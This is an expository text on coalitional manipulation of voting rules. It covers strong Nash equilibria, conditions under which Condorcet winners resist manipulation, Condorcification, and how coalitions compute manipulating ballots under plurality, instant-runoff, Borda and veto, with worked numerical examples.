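In game theory, a set of ballots, one for each voter, is a Nash equilibrium if no voter can gain by changing her ballot while the others keep theirs. It is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group of voters can gain by changing their ballots together, either. A profile is therefore immune to individual manipulation when sincere voting is a Nash equilibrium, and immune to coalitional manipulation when sincere voting is a strong Nash equilibrium. In the running example, sincere plurality voting is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one.

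An ordinary Nash equilibrium is a very weak condition in a large election. If all 100 voters in the running example voted for A, that would be a Nash equilibrium, because no single ballot could change the result. Yet 60 of those voters prefer A least, and together they could elect either of the other candidates.

Strong Nash equilibrium is much more demanding, since it has to withstand even groups whose members would have a reason to break their agreement, such as Ann and Ben. Once Ben has dropped the library, Ann does best to vote for the park, because it then goes ahead without the library. Ben has the same reason to break the agreement. Barberà and colleagues call a coalition's plan credible if no member could do better with another ballot, given everybody else's ballots. The six B-voters' plan is credible, because C needs all six votes and any of them who went back to B would let A win.

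Voting by quota also allows credible plans. In an example from Barberà and colleagues, three voters decide on three projects, each of which needs two votes. Each voter wants a different pair of projects, but all three would rather have no projects than all of them. If they vote sincerely, each project gets two votes, so all the projects pass. If nobody votes for any project, all three voters are better off, and none of them can get a project through alone. With more than three voters, only quotas of one vote or unanimity are immune to all credible plans.

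Another way to relax the standard is to limit the size of the group. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, define equilibria in which no group of at most k players can gain. Setting k at 1 gives an ordinary equilibrium, and removing the limit gives a strong one. They argue that strong equilibria often do not exist and that real groups rarely grow without limit, since people collude mainly with those they trust. Their definitions are for games in which players have private information and judge a plan by its expected payoff, but the same idea applies to the running example, where the preferences are known. If A wins ties, sincere plurality voting withstands every group of up to five voters but not every group of six.

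Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, apply the idea to majority voting between two candidates. Sincere voting is safe in such elections when voters know which candidate they prefer, but in this model they don't. One example is a legislature voting on an economic policy that might raise or lower inflation. The larger group wants higher inflation, the smaller group wants lower, and each member has only a noisy signal of the policy's effect. The paper derives a threshold for the share of voters who can coordinate. Below it, there is an approximate equilibrium in which the larger group almost certainly gets the decision it would want if everyone knew the facts. The threshold stays above zero even as the larger group shrinks towards half the electorate.

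### What counts as a sincere ballot

All these definitions depend on everyone agreeing which ballot is sincere. Durand uses two odd rules for choosing between a and b to show that convention partly determines which ballot counts as sincere.

Under inverted majority voting, each voter writes down the name of one of two candidates, and the ballot counts for the other. Suppose 60 voters prefer a and 40 prefer b. If a sincere ballot names the voter's favourite, b wins by 60 to 40, but the election is manipulable because a's supporters can make a win by writing "b". But one could equally well read a ballot marked "b" as a vote against b. On that reading, with the same rule and the same preferences, a's supporters are sincere when they write "b", a wins, and nobody can manipulate the result.

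No such relabelling helps with parity voting. Each voter puts a black or a white ball into a box, and a wins if the number of black balls is odd; otherwise b wins. Suppose 100 voters all prefer a and vote sincerely. Whichever colour is the sincere ballot for a, b wins, because the box contains either 100 black balls or none, and both numbers are even. The voters must coordinate exactly to elect the candidate they all want. Yet a single voter who knew all the other ballots could choose the winner, however large the electorate.

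The two rules differ in what Gibbard called straightforwardness. A rule is straightforward if every voter, whatever her preferences, has a dominant strategy. Inverted majority voting is straightforward, because a voter who prefers a should always write "b", but parity voting is not, because the best ball to choose depends on the balls everybody else chooses. Durand argues that most of the harm people blame on manipulability comes from a lack of straightforwardness, which forces voters to guess, gives well-informed voters an advantage, and gives polls undue influence.

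If a rule is straightforward, we can define a voter's sincere ballot as the one that is always best, and then no individual has a reason to depart from it. Durand adds that if a rule is not straightforward, no definition of sincerity makes it immune to manipulation. This is true as long as every ballot the rule accepts is the sincere ballot for some set of preferences. But straightforwardness concerns only single voters. Ann does best by voting for the park whatever Ben and Carla do, and Ben does best by voting for the library whatever Ann and Carla do, yet Ann and Ben can gain if they both vote differently.

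Under approval voting, the choice of convention can determine whether an election is manipulable. In the running example, suppose first that a sincere voter approves only her favourite. A wins with 40 approvals, as under plurality, but the election is manipulable because the 25 B-voters can elect C by approving C as well, which gives C 60. Now suppose that a sincere voter approves her top two candidates. B wins with 100 approvals, against 60 for C and 40 for A. The 35 voters who prefer C to B can withdraw their approval from B, but B still has 65 and C cannot get more than 60. The 40 voters who prefer A to B can bring B down to 60, but A cannot get more than 40. The election is therefore immune to manipulation under this convention.

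## Checking pairwise majorities against the winner

The quickest way to show that an election is coalitionally manipulable is to compare the winner head-to-head with each other candidate. Under most voting rules, a majority that prefers another candidate to the winner can elect that candidate, so the election is manipulable if the winner loses even one comparison. With m candidates, this test takes at most m−1 comparisons and doesn't require working out any insincere ballots.

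### Rules under which a majority can elect anyone

The check depends on a property that Durand and colleagues call the informed majority coalition criterion. A rule meets this criterion if any group of more than half the voters can elect any candidate c, whatever ballots the other voters cast. The majority is "informed" because it may choose its ballots after seeing all the others. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) independently defined the same property in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* and called it conditional majority determination.

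Under many rules, the majority only has to rank c first, which gives c more than half the first places. This is enough under plurality, the two-round system, instant-runoff voting, every Condorcet rule, and Bucklin's rule, which elects the candidate with the best median rank. Coombs' rule works like instant-runoff voting but eliminates the candidate with the most last places. Under this rule, the majority can make c win by all submitting the same ranking with c at the top. In each round, the lowest surviving candidate in that ranking then has more than half the last places, so c is never eliminated. Under approval voting, the majority approves only c. Under range voting, where voters grade the candidates and the highest average wins, the majority gives c the top grade and everyone else the lowest.

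The majority needs a more complicated strategy under Borda's rule. For each minority ballot, one member of the majority casts the reverse ranking, so every candidate gets the same number of points from the pair. The remaining members of the majority then make c win by ranking c first.

The coalition needs information about the other ballots to carry out this plan. Suppose 51 of 100 voters want c to beat d and e, but have to vote before the other 49. They can give c 102 points, but their 51 second places must go to d and e, so one rival gets at least 26 points. If the other 49 voters then rank that rival first and c last, the rival wins with at least 124 points to c's 102.

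Veto does not meet the criterion even with full information. In an example from Green-Armytage and colleagues, 40 voters put A last and the other 60 want A to win. For A to win, B and C would each need at least 40 votes against them, but the 60 voters can cast only 60 in total. The same paper shows that, with three candidates, a rule that gives 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for third meets the criterion exactly when s is at most ½. Borda's rule, with s equal to ½, just meets it, while veto has s equal to 1.

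### A winner who loses a pairwise contest

Suppose a rule meets the criterion, w is the current winner, and more than half the voters prefer c to w. By the criterion, these supporters of c can cast ballots that elect c however the outsiders vote, including sincerely. The profile is therefore coalitionally manipulable.

In the running example, A wins under plurality but loses to both B and C by 60 to 40. The 60 voters who put A last can elect either B or C by all voting for that candidate. Under instant-runoff voting C wins, but B beats C by 65 to 35. If those 65 voters all rank B first, including the 40 whose favourite is A, B wins a majority in the first count. Both elections are therefore manipulable. Under Borda's rule and maximin the winner is B, who loses to neither A nor C, so the check finds no manipulation.

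Suppose a rule meets the criterion. If there is a Condorcet winner and the rule elects someone else, the profile is manipulable in favour of the Condorcet winner. If every candidate loses to some other candidate, as in a majority cycle, the profile is manipulable whoever wins. A tie does not count as a loss, because half the voters are not a majority.

The connection also holds when people do not vote sincerely. Durand proved that, if voters may have any candidate as their favourite, a rule meets the criterion exactly when every strong Nash equilibrium elects a candidate who loses no pairwise contest on the voters' true preferences.

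The check does not work for veto. Take the following profile, whose group sizes come from Green-Armytage and colleagues.

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 48 | A>B>C |
| 49 | B>C>A |
| 3 | C>A>B |

This profile is immune to coalitional manipulation even though the winner, B, loses a pairwise contest to A. Under veto, B wins with 3 votes against, while C has 48 and A has 49. A majority of 51 voters prefers A to B, but they have too few votes to elect A, because both B and C would need about 49 votes against. Only the last three voters prefer C to B, and they already vote against B, so they cannot elect C either.

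### Why a Condorcet winner can still be overturned

A winner who beats every other candidate passes the check, but the profile may still be manipulable. In the earlier three-voter profile a>c>b, b>c>a and c>a>b, candidate c is the Condorcet winner. The first voter can create a cycle by submitting a>b>c, and some Condorcet rules then elect a, even though c still beats a by 2 to 1.

The same lie works in larger elections. Durand and colleagues extend the example to five or more voters by replacing the individual voters with groups of roughly equal size, and to more candidates by adding ones that do not affect the result.

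No manipulation under a Condorcet rule can lead from one profile with a Condorcet winner to another. Let w be the Condorcet winner and c the candidate the coalition wants to elect instead. More than half the voters prefer w to c, and they are outside the coalition, so their ballots stay the same and w still beats c after the manipulation. If the new ballots have a Condorcet winner, it is therefore not c, and c loses. The coalition can succeed only if the new ballots have no Condorcet winner. Durand, who traces this result to Moulin, complains that people often misread it as a proof that profiles with a Condorcet winner cannot be manipulated.

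With four voters and three candidates, a Condorcet rule can make Condorcet winners safe from manipulation. A majority needs three votes, so a cycle would need three such majorities, or nine pairwise votes. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the three, which gives at most eight, so there is always a candidate whom no other candidate beats. If the rule elects such a candidate whenever there is no Condorcet winner, it never elects a challenger to a Condorcet winner, because the challenger still loses to that winner after any manipulation.

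In general, a coalition for c has to weaken w in the contest with some third candidate e by ranking w below e, a tactic called burying. The coalition cannot change the ballots of voters who prefer w to c, so w keeps at least N(w>c,e) votes against e, where N(w>c,e) is the number of voters who prefer w to both c and e.

In the running example, B is the Condorcet winner, and 25 voters rank B first, so N(B>A,C) is 25. The 40 voters who prefer A to B can therefore cut B's score against C from 65 to 25, and the 35 who prefer C to B can cut B's score against A from 60 to 25. Whether either group gains depends on what the rule does when there is no Condorcet winner.

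### Four conditions that guarantee immunity

Each of the four conditions below describes a Condorcet winner that no coalition can defeat under certain rules. All four can be checked from the voters' rankings without constructing a manipulation. Here n is the number of voters, w is the candidate being checked, and c and e are any other candidates.

**Resistant Condorcet winner.** A candidate w is resistant if, for every c and e,

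N(w>c,e) > n/2.

No coalition can defeat a resistant Condorcet winner w by burying it, because the voters outside the coalition are enough to give w a majority in every pairwise contest. However the coalition votes, w remains the Condorcet winner of the submitted ballots and wins, so the profile is immune to coalitional manipulation under every Condorcet rule.

With three candidates, preferring w to both others means ranking w first, so w is resistant only if more than half the voters rank w first. With more candidates, w can be resistant with fewer first places. In Durand's example with nine voters and five candidates, one voter ranks A first, and each of the other four candidates has two voters who rank that candidate first and A second. For any two rivals, five of the nine voters prefer A to both, so A is resistant even though only one voter ranks A first.

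Durand and colleagues also proved a converse. If w is a Condorcet winner but not resistant, some Condorcet rule is manipulable in that profile. Some pair c and e has N(w>c,e) at most n/2, and we can name them so that e does not beat c. If the supporters of c all put c first, e second and w third, then w no longer beats e, e still does not beat c, and every candidate other than e still loses to w. There is then no Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet rule can elect c.

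That argument uses a different rule for each profile, but for any number of candidates m ≥ 6, Durand built a single Condorcet rule that is manipulable in every profile without a resistant Condorcet winner. When the ballots have no Condorcet winner, the rule turns the order of the last m−3 names on each ballot into a number and uses the sum of these numbers to pick the winner. A coalition can use the top three places on its ballots to ensure that there is no Condorcet winner, and one of its members can then choose the winner by ordering the lower places.

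**Pair-safe Condorcet winner.** A candidate w is pair-safe if, for every c and e, which may be the same candidate,

N(w>c,e) > N(c>w).

The idea is easiest to see with maximin, which scores each candidate by their worst pairwise contest. After a manipulation for c, c's score is at most N(c>w), because every voter who prefers c to w already counts for c in that contest. The score of w is at least the smallest value of N(w>c,e) over all other candidates e. If this minimum is larger than N(c>w), w stays ahead of c and the manipulation fails.

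Durand shows that a pair-safe winner also protects three other Condorcet rules:

- Ranked pairs goes through the pairwise results from the largest majority to the smallest, accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle, and elects the candidate at the top.
- Schulze's rule also counts indirect wins. A chain of pairwise results from x to y is as strong as its weakest link, and the rule elects a candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.
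- Young's rule elects the candidate who would become the Condorcet winner after the removal of the fewest voters.

Under the first two rules, as under maximin, c cannot win if w gets more votes against each opponent than c gets against w. Young's rule lacks this property and needs a separate proof.

**Set-safe Condorcet winner.** Here the coalition's gains against several candidates are added up. A candidate w is set-safe if, for every c,

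[N(w>c) − n/2] + Σₑ min(0, N(w>c,e) − n/2) > 0,

where the sum runs over all candidates e other than w and c. The first term is how far w is above half the votes against c. Each term in the sum is how far the coalition could push w below half against e, and it is zero if the coalition cannot push w below half. The condition requires w's lead over c to exceed all these possible shortfalls put together.

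The set-safe check also suits rules based on Borda scores, which are sums of pairwise votes. Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, and Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates everyone at or below the average. To make c win under either rule, the coalition must bring w's score down to the average or lower while c remains. If w is set-safe, its score stays above the average in every group of survivors that includes c.

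The condition also rules out manipulation under Kemeny's rule, which finds the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters and elects the candidate at its top. For c to win, the chosen ranking would have to put c first, above w. But if w is set-safe, moving w to the top of any such ranking reduces the number of disagreements, so that ranking cannot have had the fewest.

Dodgson's rule is a partial exception. It elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. A simplified version counts only the missing pairwise votes, and having a set-safe winner protects that version from manipulation but not the original. Durand gives an example with 100 voters and five candidates, here called A to E.

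| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 40 | A>B>C>D>E |
| 36 | B>A>C>D>E |
| 12 | C>D>A>B>E |
| 12 | C>E>A>B>D |

A beats B with 64 votes, 14 above half. A coalition for B can push A down to 40 votes against C, 10 below half, but cannot take A below 52 against D or E. The total is 14 − 10 = +4, and A also passes the test against the other challengers, so A is set-safe. Suppose the 36 voters who prefer B to A move A to the bottom of their ballots. B then needs 15 more votes against A, and each takes one swap. A needs 11 more votes against C, but each takes at least two swaps because A first has to pass D or E. B wins because it needs 15 swaps and A needs at least 22.

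**Super Condorcet winner.** This condition is about first places instead of pairwise votes. For any group K of at least two candidates that includes w, count how many voters rank w first among the candidates in K, and let k be the size of the group. A candidate w is a super Condorcet winner if, for every such group,

first places of w within K > n/k.

w has more than an equal share of the first places no matter how many rivals drop out. Applied to groups of two candidates, this condition is the ordinary definition of a Condorcet winner.

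Durand introduced the notion to explain why instant-runoff voting is so hard to manipulate. To elect c, a coalition must get w eliminated while c is still in the race. In any such round, everyone who ranks w first among the remaining candidates prefers w to c, so they are outside the coalition and their ballots have not changed. Candidate w therefore still has an above-average count and cannot be eliminated, because the rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest count. The same argument covers the exhaustive ballot, in which people vote again in every round, and Condorcet-IRV, which uses instant-runoff voting only when there is no Condorcet winner.

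### How the conditions are related

The first three form a chain:

resistant ⇒ set-safe ⇒ pair-safe ⇒ Condorcet winner.

If w is resistant, every term in the set-safe sum is zero and the first term is positive. If w is set-safe, dropping all the terms except those for c and one other candidate e leaves N(w>c) + N(w>c,e) > n. Since N(w>c) + N(c>w) = n, this is the pair-safe condition. Setting e = c in that condition gives N(w>c) > N(c>w), so w beats c. Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Young's rule are therefore also protected when the winner is set-safe.

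Every super Condorcet winner is a Condorcet winner, but the notion is otherwise independent of the chain. These profiles, all but the first from Durand, show that none of the arrows can be reversed.

| Profile | Condorcet winner | Is | Is not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The running example | B | Condorcet winner | pair-safe |
| 2 A>B>C>D, 6 B>A>C>D, 5 C>A>B>D, 6 D>A>B>C | A | pair-safe | set-safe |
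| The 100-voter Dodgson example | A | set-safe | resistant |
| The nine-voter example with one first place | A | resistant | super |
| 5 B>A>C, 4 A>C>B, 2 C>A>B | A | super | pair-safe |

In the second profile, A has 13 of 19 votes against B, which is 3.5 above half. A coalition for B can bring A down to 8 votes against C and 7 against D, which are 1.5 and 2.5 below half. These three differences sum to −0.5, so A narrowly fails to be set-safe.

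Each of the four conditions is sufficient for immunity under the rules it protects, but none is necessary. In the running example, B is not pair-safe, since 25 is less than 40, the number of voters who prefer A to B. Maximin is still immune there, for the following reasons.

- The 40 supporters of A cannot raise A's score above 40. The other 60 voters put both B and C above A, so B and C each have at least 60 votes against A. B and C share 100 votes in their own contest, so one of them has at least 50 there. That candidate's maximin score is at least 50, and A loses.
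- The 35 supporters of C cannot raise C's score above 35. They can bring B down to 25 by burying B under A, but the 40 outsiders who rank A first guarantee A at least 40 votes in every contest, so C still does not win.

In both cases burying hurts B but helps the wrong candidate. Condorcet-IRV is manipulable in this same profile, however, because 11 of the C-voters can elect C by burying B. The profile therefore has no resistant Condorcet winner, but that alone does not show which Condorcet rules are manipulable.

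The set-safe condition is not necessary either. A is not set-safe in the last profile of the table, but Durand checks that Baldwin's, Nanson's and Kemeny's rules are all immune there.

For instant-runoff voting, suppose 30 voters rank X>Z>Y, 45 rank Y>X>Z and 25 rank Z>X>Y. Z is eliminated, and X then beats Y by 55 to 45. X has less than a third of the first places, so X is not a super Condorcet winner, but the election is still immune to manipulation. Some of Y's 45 supporters could vote for Z to eliminate X, but Y would then lose to Z, whom the other 55 voters all prefer. Z's 25 supporters already vote for Z and cannot prevent Z's elimination. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, proved that immune elections without a super Condorcet winner become vanishingly rare in large electorates if all rankings are equally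 likely.

An election is manipulable under a qualifying rule if the winner loses a pairwise contest, and it is immune if the winner is sufficiently strong. Otherwise, finding out requires a direct search for ballots that a coalition could cast to change the winner.

### Adding a Condorcet test to a rule

Any voting rule f has a Condorcet version f*, which elects the Condorcet winner if the ballots have one and otherwise applies f. Black's rule and Condorcet-IRV are examples. Durand and colleagues call turning f into f* Condorcification.

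If f meets the informed majority coalition criterion, every profile that is manipulable under f* is also manipulable under f, so the step can remove opportunities for manipulation but never creates new ones. Both Durand and colleagues and Green-Armytage and colleagues proved this. The proof takes a profile R that is immune under f and shows that it is also immune under f*.

1. Let w be the winner under f. Nobody beats w in a pairwise contest, since otherwise R would be manipulable by the argument given earlier. So nobody except w can be the Condorcet winner, and f* also elects w.
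2. Suppose the supporters of some c have ballots that make f* elect c. Let Q be the resulting set of ballots. Everyone who prefers c to w already counted for c in R, so c still does not beat w in Q and is not the Condorcet winner there.
3. Since f* elects c in Q, Q has no Condorcet winner at all, and f* must have applied f. So f also elects c in Q.
4. The same coalition could therefore have manipulated f in R, which contradicts the assumption that R is immune under f.

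The added step often makes a rule strictly less manipulable. If R has a resistant Condorcet winner and f elects someone else, R is manipulable under f but not under f*. The nine-voter example is such a profile for instant-runoff voting, which eliminates A in the first round although A would beat any of the others by 7 to 2. Durand and colleagues use this fact about resistant Condorcet winners to show that, for some numbers of voters and candidates, the step strictly reduces the manipulability of plurality, the two-round system, instant-runoff voting, and Borda's, Bucklin's and Coombs' rules.

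However, Green-Armytage and colleagues proved that with only three candidates, the step does not change which profiles are manipulable under instant-runoff voting. In the running example, the step changes the winner from C to B and the successful coalition from B's supporters to C's.

The step also doesn't make plurality safe from manipulation in the running example. B now wins, but if 15 of the A-voters submit A>C>B, B and C tie 50 to 50 in their pairwise contest, so there is no Condorcet winner and A wins on first places. The manipulation needs exactly 15 such ballots, because B is still the Condorcet winner with 14, and C becomes the Condorcet winner with 16.

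The theorem needs its condition on f. Veto does not meet it, and adding the Condorcet test can make veto more vulnerable to manipulation. In the profile with groups of 48, 49 and 3 voters, veto elects B and is immune to manipulation. With the test added, B still wins the sincere vote because the ballots form a cycle, but the 51 voters who prefer A to B can now make A the Condorcet winner by all ranking A first.

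If voters can be indifferent between candidates, the definition of a Condorcet winner also matters. The theorem holds if w must have the support of more than half of all voters in each contest. It can fail if w only needs more supporters than opponents. Durand gives an example with approval voting and nine voters:

| Voters | Preferences | Approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | a>c>b | a |
| 3 | c>a>b | a and c |
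| 4 | b first, a and c equal | b |

Approval voting elects a with five approvals, and nobody can manipulate the result. The three voters who prefer c can withdraw their approval from a, but then b wins. But c is a Condorcet winner on the looser definition, beating a by 3 votes to 2 and b by 5 to 4. If the rule elects c for that reason, the first two voters can rank b above c. This leaves no Condorcet winner even on the looser definition, so a wins on approvals.

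Critics of Condorcet rules object that a voter can sometimes get a better result by abstaining. Durand replies that if abstention counts as a possible ballot, the theorem covers this kind of manipulation too. In any election where abstaining helps a voter under f*, the original rule f was already manipulable, though perhaps in another way.

Among rules that meet the criterion, any set of manipulable profiles that cannot be made smaller occurs under at least one Condorcet rule. Someone designing a voting rule to be as hard as possible to manipulate can therefore limit the search to Condorcet rules.

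The theorem does not show that existing Condorcet rules are less manipulable than instant-runoff voting, because it compares each rule only with its own modified version, and maximin is not a modified version of instant-runoff voting. In the running example, instant-runoff voting is manipulable and maximin is immune. The reverse is true if 45 voters rank B>A>C, 35 rank A>B>C and 20 rank C>A>B. Both rules elect A, who is a super Condorcet winner, so instant-runoff voting is immune. Under maximin, the 45 voters who prefer B can submit B>C>A. A's worst score then falls from 55 to 35, while B's stays at 45 and C's at 20, so B wins.

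## Finding the coalition's ballots under each voting rule

The pairwise check cannot always tell whether a coalition can win, and even when it shows that one can, it may not show which ballots to cast. Because the outsiders' votes are fixed, one can find those ballots by counting what the outsiders give each candidate and then working out what the supporters of c could add to make c win.

Trying every combination of ballots is impractical in all but the smallest elections. Sixty supporters can split among the six rankings of three candidates in about 8.3 million ways, and among the 24 rankings of four candidates in more than 10²⁰ ways. Under most rules, however, only a few kinds of ballot are worth considering.

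### Compromising and burying

Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, distinguishes two basic tactics. Compromising means giving c a better place than the voter sincerely would, and burying means giving w a worse one. Both can occur in the same electorate:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 49 | R>L>F |
| 24 | L>R>F |
| 24 | L>F>R |
| 3 | F>L>R |

Under plurality, R wins the sincere vote with 49 votes to L's 48. The three F-voters can compromise by voting for L, who then wins with 51. Under Borda's rule and maximin, L wins when everyone votes sincerely, but the 49 R-voters can elect R by burying L below F. L's Borda score then drops from 148 to 99, while R has 122 and F has 79. Under maximin, L's worst pairwise score drops from 51 to 48, one vote below R's 49.

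Burying is useless under plurality, the two-round system and instant-runoff voting. A ballot counts for one candidate at a time under these rules, so the order of the candidates below c has no effect while c is still in the race. Compromising is useless under veto and Coombs' rule, where only last places matter. A voter who prefers c to w doesn't have c in last place while w remains, so moving c higher changes nothing.

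Compromising alone also fails under a Condorcet rule if w is the Condorcet winner. Raising c changes only c's pairwise comparisons, and the supporters already rank c above w, so w still beats every other candidate.

### Plurality, approval and range voting

Under plurality, the supporters of c should all vote for c. They succeed if

N(c>w) > F(w),

where N(c>w) is the number of supporters and F(w) is the number of voters who rank w first. If the two numbers are equal, the tie-break decides. Strictly speaking, c must also beat every third candidate's votes from the outsiders, but w had at least as many votes as any third candidate to begin with, so beating w is enough.

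In the running example, the test gives 60 > 40 for both challengers. This result depends on the voters' full rankings, not just their first choices. If the 35 C-voters ranked C>A>B and the 25 B-voters ranked B>A>C, the sincere count would still be 40, 35 and 25, but C would have only 35 supporters and B only 25, so neither could overtake A.

Approval and range voting are almost as simple. The supporters of c approve only c under approval voting, and give c the highest grade and everyone else the lowest under range voting. Here one also has to check whether a third candidate would win, because w may lose votes that came from the supporters of c. In the earlier nine-voter approval example, this helped b rather than c.

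### Two-round system and instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting elects C in the running example. B beats C head-to-head, so B wins if it survives the first count. Suppose eight of the 40 A-voters rank B first. The first count is then A 32, B 33 and C 35. A is eliminated, the remaining A-ballots pass to B, and B beats C by 65 to 35. With only seven such voters, A would have 33 votes and B 32, so B would be eliminated and C would beat A as before. By compromising, the eight voters get their second choice instead of their last. The same eight votes work under the two-round system, since they put B and C in the second round.

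No coalition can elect A. The other 60 voters all put A last, so A would lose a final against either opponent.

The task is harder when w beats c head-to-head, because the supporters must then get w eliminated before the final and leave c to face a weaker finalist, d. Some of them may have to rank d first.

This tactic could not work in the previous section's example with X, Y and Z because X's voters preferred Z to Y. Suppose instead that 30 voters rank X>Y>Z, 45 rank Y>X>Z and 25 rank Z>X>Y. X still wins the sincere vote, beating Y by 55 to 45 after Z is eliminated. But if six of Y's voters submit Z>Y>X, the first count is X 30, Y 39 and Z 31. X is eliminated, and Y beats Z by 69 to 31.

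Green-Armytage calls this tactic "push-over". It works by helping a candidate whom the coalition doesn't want to elect, so it is neither compromising nor burying. Any number of helpers from six to fourteen works, while five or fifteen would create a tie for last place. Too many helpers can make the tactic fail. With sixteen, Y would have only 29 first places and would be eliminated before X.

If there is a separate second round, the six voters can switch back to Y, who then wins by 75 to 25. Under instant-runoff voting, their ballots still count for Z. Durand points out that a two-round system with a single set of ballots also rules out some manipulations, because voters can't change their votes between rounds.

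For a two-round election with separate votes, Green-Armytage tries each possible opponent d and checks two conditions.

1. **The final.** Count everyone who prefers c to w, c to d, or both. They must be a majority. Supporters of c will vote for c in the final even if they like d better, while outsiders vote for c only if they really prefer c to d.
2. **The first round.** The supporters must be able to put both c and d in the top two.

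To check the second condition, let T be the highest first-round score that the outsiders give to anyone other than c and d, and let F(d) be the number of outsiders who rank d first. No outsider ranks c first, since they all prefer w. To place c and d above everyone else without relying on ties, the supporters therefore need

(T+1) + max(0, T+1−F(d)) ≤ N(c>w).

In the push-over example, T is 30 and F(Z) is 25, so the supporters need 31 votes for Y and 6 for Z, a total of 37, and they have 45.

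With three candidates, instant-runoff voting needs the same first-round test, but the votes lent to d count for d in the final. With more candidates, the coalition may have to control several rounds. Green-Armytage goes through every elimination order that ends with c winning and checks whether the coalition has enough votes in each round to keep every other remaining candidate above the one due to be eliminated. A vote given to one candidate must stay there until that candidate is eliminated. With m candidates there are (m−1)! orders to check, which is 6 for four candidates and 362,880 for ten.

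This search is unnecessary when a Condorcet winner has more than a third of the first places. Green-Armytage proved that both rules then elect that candidate, w, and that the election is immune to coalitional manipulation. Under instant-runoff voting, w cannot be eliminated while at least three candidates remain, because the candidate with the fewest votes has at most a third of them. Under the two-round system, w always reaches the final, because at most two candidates can have more than a third. Under both rules w then wins, because the majority who prefer w to c vote sincerely. X narrowly fails the one-third condition, with 30 votes out of 100.

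Coombs' rule also requires a search through orders of elimination, but the supporters never have to divide their votes. Their best plan is for all of them to rank last whichever candidate is due to go out next. In the running example, Coombs' rule elects B. The 35 C-voters can put B last, but C has 40 last places from the A-voters, so C still goes out first. A has 60 last places from outsiders and would also be eliminated, so the election is immune.

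### Borda and other scoring rules

A scoring rule gives s₁ points for first place, s₂ for second, and so on down to sₘ. Every supporter should put c first, because moving c to the top of a ballot gives c more points and can only move other candidates down. In *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, Pritchard and Wilson call this a dominant strategy for the coalition. The harder part is distributing the points for the lower places so that no rival gets enough to catch c.

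Let k be the number of supporters. Once they have all put c first, c's total is fixed. For each rival d, define

room(d) = c's total − the points d gets from the outsiders.

The coalition must give d fewer than room(d) points. For each ranking r with c at the top, let yᵣ be the number of supporters who submit it, and let s(d,r) be the number of points it gives d. The coalition can elect c if there are whole numbers yᵣ ≥ 0 such that

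Σᵣ yᵣ = k, and Σᵣ yᵣ s(d,r) < room(d) for every rival d.

If c wins ties against d, "<" becomes "≤" for that rival. The problem is an integer linear programme, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Pritchard and Wilson use a larger version that also chooses which voters should join. If the numbers don't have to be whole, the problem becomes an ordinary linear programme, which is much easier to solve.

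For the running example one can do this by hand. Borda's rule elects B, and there are two challengers to check.

- **A has 40 supporters.** They already put A first, which gives A 80 points. The other 60 voters give B 85 points and C 95, so A is behind both before the supporters have awarded any second places.
- **C has 35 supporters.** C gets 70 points from them and 25 from the B-voters, for a total of 95. The outsiders give B 90 points and A 80, so B has room for fewer than 5 more and A for fewer than 15. But the supporters have 35 second places to award, at one point each.

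The election is therefore immune under Borda's rule.

Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy found a way to test any scoring rule without solving the programme, provided that votes can be divided into fractions. Arrange the rivals in order of room, starting with the smallest. The coalition can elect c exactly when, for every j from 1 to m−1,

the sum of the j smallest rooms > k × the sum of the j lowest point values.

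These conditions are clearly necessary, because any j rivals must get at least the points for the j lowest places on every ballot. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy proved that they are also sufficient. One of their examples, scaled up to nine voters, uses Borda's rule with four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | B>A>C>D |
| 2 | B>A>D>C |
| 1 | C>B>A>D |
| 1 | C>A>D>B |
| 1 | C>D>A>B |
| 2 | D>A>C>B |

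A wins with 16 points, ahead of B with 14, C with 13 and D with 11. Five of the nine voters prefer B to A, so the pairwise check shows that they can elect B. To find suitable ballots, we first put B at the top of all five, which gives B 15 points. The four outsiders give A 7 points, C 8 and D 9, so the room below B's total is 8 points for A, 7 for C and 6 for D. The three conditions become 6 > 0, 13 > 5 and 21 > 15, and all hold.

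The coalition can fill in its ballots one at a time, giving second place to the rival with the fewest points so far, third place to the next, and last place to the rival with the most. This produces three ballots B>A>C>D and two ballots B>D>C>A. B finishes with 15 points and each rival with 13. Three of the five supporters put A second, although they want to unseat A, because ranking A lower would have given more points to C and D.

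This method works here but does not always find a solution when one exists. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* that the general problem is NP-hard even for two manipulators.

Requiring whole ballots can also matter with only three candidates. In the earlier eight-voter example with scores of 7, 6 and 0, B's rivals have room for 14 and 17 points. The total of 31 exceeds the 30 points for five second places, so the conditions hold. But each rival can take only two second places, so the fifth would put one of them over its limit.

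Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy give another example, with 21 voters and scores of 1, 0.9 and 0. Eight supporters have eight second places to award, worth 7.2 points in total, and their candidate's two rivals have room for 0.4 and 7.1 points. The total room of 7.5 points is large enough, but the first rival can't take any second places and the other can take only seven, which leaves one over.

Veto is a scoring rule too, but it is easier to count votes against. The votes against c all come from outsiders, because a supporter of c always likes w less. The coalition can't reduce that number, V(c), so it must raise every rival above it. If O(d) is the number of outsiders who vote against d, the supporters need

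Σ max(0, V(c)+1−O(d)) ≤ N(c>w),

where the sum runs over every candidate d other than c. Again, a favourable tie-break can lower the requirement.

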